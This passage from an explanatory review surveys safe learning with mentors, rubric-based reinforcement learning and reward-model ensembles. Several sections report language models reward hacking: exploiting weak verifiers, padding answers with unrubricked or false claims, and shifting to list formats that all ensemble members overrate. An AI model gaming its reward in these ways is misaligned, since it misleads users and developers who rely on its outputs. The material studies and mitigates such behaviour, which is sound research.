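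Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. There the agent has to earn reward as well as stay safe, and it can't start again after a mistake. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though it asks less and less often. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as

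T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, an agent that describes each situation with one number would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers, it would ask about 530,000, more than one every two steps, and it would need around 10⁴⁴ steps to bring the rate down to one question per hundred steps. The guarantee therefore shows that such learning is possible, but not that it is practical for a robot with a camera. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions. Alice's training maps might provide that data, but the robot would still have to learn everything about lava by asking.

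Unlike IRD, this approach needs no list of possible rewards. An agent can copy the mentor's decision to go round the lava without knowing the reward for driving into it. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if she would drive into the lava, the agent will too.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a different signal for when to get help, the agent's own estimate of future reward. When this estimate falls too low, the agent lets a trusted mentor policy act. It also hands over control at random, but less often over time. These random handovers let the agent learn from actions that at least one mentor would take, without trying actions that all mentors avoid.

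### When asking fails

Asking helps only if the answer arrives in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in the three seconds a passenger might need to understand a question and reply. The car therefore needs a safe default, such as slowing down, or it must ask earlier. Asking earlier is easier for a known but untested hazard than for one nobody has imagined.

An agent may also have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of zero. Acting can earn at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount. An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out where acting would help. The paper gives a cautious method that works when situations are drawn independently from one fixed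 distribution, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

Sometimes Alice doesn't know the answer. Suppose she is wrong with probability e when the robot asks whether the cells on the small map are harmful. With three equally likely weights, her answer is then worth

5.3 − 14.7e

points to the averaging robot. At an error rate of 10%, it is worth 3.9. Above about 36%, the robot should ignore her. If she guesses by tossing a coin and the robot trusts her anyway, it gets 4 points on average, compared with the 6 it would have had without asking. Allowing her to say "I don't know" would help, but only if she recognises that she doesn't.

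A robot may also calculate that asking has no value. The robot with only a brightness sensor does so because it prefers the lava route under every reward it considers, and no answer it expects could change its choice. A better method of selecting questions wouldn't help, because it would rely on the same mistaken beliefs.

A separate check for unfamiliar readings, like the distance check in the work on mentors, could still make the robot ask. But Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between situations perfectly, and they note that detecting unfamiliar input reliably is still a major open problem. If lava looks exactly like dirt, local generalisation also fails, because the mentor's advice to drive over dirt would be disastrous on lava. Random handovers might save the robot, but if it hands over on 1% of steps, the chance that it does so just before reaching the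 lava is only about 1%.

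## Reward uncertainty in language-model training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often write rewards much like Alice's. Software can check the final answer to a maths problem, but no such check exists for medical advice. The developer can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the verifier, checks which criteria each answer meets, and those results and the weights determine the reward.

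### Rubrics as feature-based rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard formula. Criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. If the verifier decides that the criterion holds, gₖ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

R = (Σ₊ wₖ gₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|,

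where Σ₊ covers the positive weights and Σ₋ the negative ones. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, this is a linear reward with one yes-or-no feature per criterion.

Suppose someone with severe chest pain asks for advice (the weights are illustrative).

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance | 5 | Yes | No |
| Lists possible causes | 2 | No | Yes |
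| Explains the usual tests | 2 | No | Yes |
| Describes risk factors | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |

The long answer gets the higher reward, although it leaves out the one thing the person needs. Adding an invented fact would not lower its reward, because no criterion covers false statements. False statements have a weight of zero, as lava did in Alice's proxy.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same kind of trade-off in a model trained to give clinical advice. As training went on, the model's answers covered more of the rubric but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria held back from training. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that they had to be met together. This recovered a third of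 the loss, so part of the problem came from adding the criteria up.

Alice's robot met its hazard on a new map, but in language-model training, unfamiliar answers can appear even when the prompts stay the same. A developer writes a rubric with ordinary answers in mind, but training favours any answer that scores well, including kinds the developer has never read.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. The verifier was either the cheap but error-prone GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then judged the answers with and without the rubrics.

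Training exploited the weak verifier's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. On the medical prompts, the whole panel rejected 39% of the weak verifier's new credit (weighted by importance) early in training and 65% at the end. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the weak verifier had accepted an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion required.

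But a better verifier can't correct an omission in the rubric. The panel preferred the medical model trained with the stronger verifier to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

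The researchers' explanation is that a rubric writer can easily list what an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might be misleading or bloated. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Even in HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight rewarded presence. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria on errors and unwanted content that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

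This evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. The panel also consists of language models, which may share blind spots with the verifiers. But the pattern held in all four main runs. Mahmoud and colleagues also report that Yun He and colleagues (2025) had earlier seen models fool the verifier by writing long evaluations of their own work, and had proposed extra criteria to prevent it.

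Adding criteria to a rubric after a model exploits it is like Alice adding a lava penalty after an accident. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts by simulating how a model might exploit it. This can only fix faults that the simulation finds.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) drops a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't rely on one fixed template. If the criteria have equal weights and equal chances of being dropped, the average reward over many draws is the same as the full rubric's, so any benefit must come from how training responds to a changing reward. The method can't supply a criterion that was never in the rubric.

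*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the exploitation of rubrics as "overfitting to a point estimate", meaning that training treats a single guess about the reward as certain. Researchers had already tried keeping several guesses about a different kind of reward, which a neural network learns from people's choices.

### Measuring disagreement between reward models

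A network of this kind is called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the network until its rewards predict their choices. If two answers get rewards r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

1 / (1 + e^(r₁ − r₂)).

A difference of one point therefore predicts a 73% preference for the better answer.

A neural network has far too many weights for a developer to compute a full posterior over them, as one can for three grass weights. A common substitute is an ensemble, which means training several reward models from different random starting points and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If k models give an answer the rewards R₁, …, Rₖ, the developer can combine them in three ways:

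- mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ
- minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ
- mean minus a penalty: R̄ − λ × (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

The last sum is the variance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Taking the minimum is the same rule as worst-case planning in the grid worlds, applied to answers instead of routes.

Suppose three reward models score two answers. Answer A is sound, while answer B is off-topic but happens to exploit an error in model 1. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

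| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 3 | 4.7 | 2 |

B has the higher mean, because one large error outweighs two sensible scores. A has the higher minimum, and also the higher penalised mean for any λ above 1/16.

As with routes, the minimum is meaningful only if the rewards share a zero point. Preferences determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to the rewards for all of that prompt's answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

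### The first ensemble studies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its labels for pairs of answers. To imitate disagreement between people, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels wrong.

The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% (70% in the abstract) when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the true reward, but optimising the minimum or the penalised mean did not.

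In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem, but removing it also required a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5 times when the researchers trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% when they penalised the variance. Training on the mean had evidently moved the language model towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

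Eisenstein and colleagues used preference data from people and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the models were about equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Rewards with different lava weights likewise match on the training data and differ elsewhere.

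The researchers then used ensembles of five reward models to pick summaries. The chosen summaries beat the starting model's on 90% of prompts when the five had different pretraining and on 87.3% when they shared it, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may have missed errors that it shared with the others. A second judge, a separate language model, also favoured the ensembles but found more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs.

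The two studies also differ on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation. But the differences between rules were generally small, and more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models.

### Why reward models can agree on a bad answer

Suppose a third answer, C, is a long list that doesn't really respond to the question. The three models give it 8, 9 and 8, but its true reward is 2. C beats A by 3 points under both the mean and the minimum. Its variance equals A's, so no value of λ would change the result. All three models overvalue C, just as the robot's candidate rewards all overvalued lava.

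Eisenstein and colleagues found real cases of this kind. In their data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. After training against an ensemble, about 50% of answers were. Summaries doubled in length when the model was rewarded for quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensembles favoured these changes.

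Models that learn from the same data tend to extrapolate in the same way. In the summarisation data, people preferred slightly longer summaries. Suppose the data contain only summaries of 20 to 40 words, and a few more words help a little within that range. Five reward models could all learn this trend correctly and still disagree about which 30-word summary is best. Given an 80-word summary, they might all continue the trend and overrate it, although no person judged one that long. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data.

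If reward models share even some errors, combining them loses most of its protective value. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of overrating a strange answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If half of that 20% comes from a flaw in their shared training data, all five overrate it at least 10% of the time, and adding more models trained on the same data barely helps.

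Harder optimisation also makes a shared error easier to find. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits such an error. A set of 16 samples contains at least one of these answers about 1.6% of the time, and a set of 12,500 almost certainly does. Once such an answer has been sampled, reinforcement learning can make it common.

This helps to explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. Their experiments defined a good response as one that the large reward model scored highly. If that model scored lists as highly as the small models did, the small models' high scores for lists would not have appeared as errors.

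Pretraining each ensemble member differently reduces the overlap but takes a great deal of computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles made by fine-tuning need extra memory and computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several later methods that need less. In some, the members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small add-on modules. Another averages the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing more of the network saves memory and computation but makes the members more likely to make the same mistake.

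### Discounting uncertain rewards

Several papers from 2026 build uncertainty into training or answer selection in other ways. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between value estimates, σₘ, with disagreement between human raters, σₕ. An action with average estimated value μ gets the score

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where α and β set the importance of the two kinds of disagreement. The method assumes that the expected gap between the written reward and the true one is no larger than some increasing function of σₘ and σₕ. In other words, where both kinds of disagreement are small, the reward can't be far wrong.

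Answer C violates this assumption. If the three reward models' scores are used as the value estimates, the raters agree and λα is 1, then A scores 3.4, B scores 1.1 and C scores 5.3. The discount rules out B, but C still ranks first. Asking people as well as models helps only if the people notice the fault. If they all like long lists, σₕ is small too.

The formula also favors uncertainty when values are negative, because dividing a loss by a larger number makes it smaller. A guaranteed loss of 4 scores −4, but an uncertain loss of 10 with a denominator of 5 scores −2, so the agent would choose the uncertain loss. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive μ. A developer could avoid the problem by shifting all the values above zero, but the size of the shift would then affect the agent's choice.

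Singha tested the method on grid worlds and simulated walking robots, with synthetic raters, rather than on language models. In a 10 × 10 grid, the goal was worth +10 and three trap cells gave a reward that the agent was not supposed to collect. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Average reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha says this is intentional, since the agent gives up the trap rewards. But reaching the goal once in an episode adds 10 to the reward, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom got there. Counting only trap visits would also favour an agent that never moved. A separate comparison in the paper gives much lower counts for a grid of the same size, 141 visits for the baseline and 10 for Singha's method.

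### Training against a set of plausible rewards

Liu and colleagues don't need several networks to disagree. They set the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, on a reference policy's behaviour, to a number r and train the agent against the worst reward that fits:

max over π of min over R of J(π, R),

where J(π, R) is the average reward of policy π under R. They solve the inner minimisation exactly. After rescaling, the worst-case gain over the reference policy is

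r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is how far the new policy's average proxy reward is above the reference policy's, in standard deviations. χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference policy's, and is zero if the two policies behave identically.

For example, suppose a reference model writes lists for 8% of prompts and a new model does so for 50%, with no other change. Then χ² is about 2.4. If P is 1, the worst-case gain is about 0.38 when r is 0.9, but about −0.52 when r is 0.5. At the weaker correlation, the same increase in proxy reward doesn't justify such a large change in behaviour. This calculation can penalise the shift towards lists even if every reward model scores it highly.

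The guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. It also assumes that the true reward has the chosen correlation, r, with the proxy. A developer has to choose r without having the true reward, and if r is too high, the calculation underestimates how bad the worst case could be.

In another version, the true reward must be a linear function of known features. The worst-case reward is then a short list of feature weights, which shows the developer where the policy is vulnerable. But if the features are a rubric's criteria and none of them covers false statements, no reward in the set can directly penalise false statements.

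In five environments, both versions of Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that relies on a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. Both versions are designed to maximise worst-case return, so this result mainly shows that the optimisation works. Liu and colleagues also report higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of correlations, which is better evidence that the caution is useful.

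### Cautious scores for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the probability that the final answer will be correct. Its training labels come from letting a language model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* that these scores tend to be too high when used by a model weaker than the one that produced the labels. For example, a strong model might finish 80% of solutions correctly from a certain step, and a weaker one only 50%.

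They treat the members of an ensemble as a small hypothesis space and give each one a weight. A separate network first estimates how reliable each member is for the problem at hand. The method then shifts weight towards members with lower scores:

weight of member m ∝ reliabilityₘ × exp(−rₘ / τ),

where rₘ is the member's score and a smaller τ means more caution. Suppose three equally reliable members give a step 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. With τ = 0.2, their weights are about 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57, and the combined score is 0.57, between the average of 0.67 and the minimum of 0.5. The combined score can never be lower than the lowest member's. If all three gave 0.9 to a step that leads nowhere, it would still be 0.9.

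Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks that combine images with reasoning. It reduced the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 17.2% compared with an ordinary process reward model. When used to choose the best of 16 answers, the method averaged 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model. Taking the most common of the 16 answers gave 54.3%, and generating only one answer gave 51.8%. Leaving out the shift towards lower scores reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

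The method assumes that errors are usually overestimates. If the model solving the problems were stronger than the one that produced the labels, the shift would make the scores less accurate. The researchers used the scores only at test time, to choose between answers and to set the amount of computation for each problem, which puts much less pressure on a reward model than training against it does. The network that estimates reliability was trained on a held-out fifth of the original training set, so it saw few problems unlike those used to train the ensemble.
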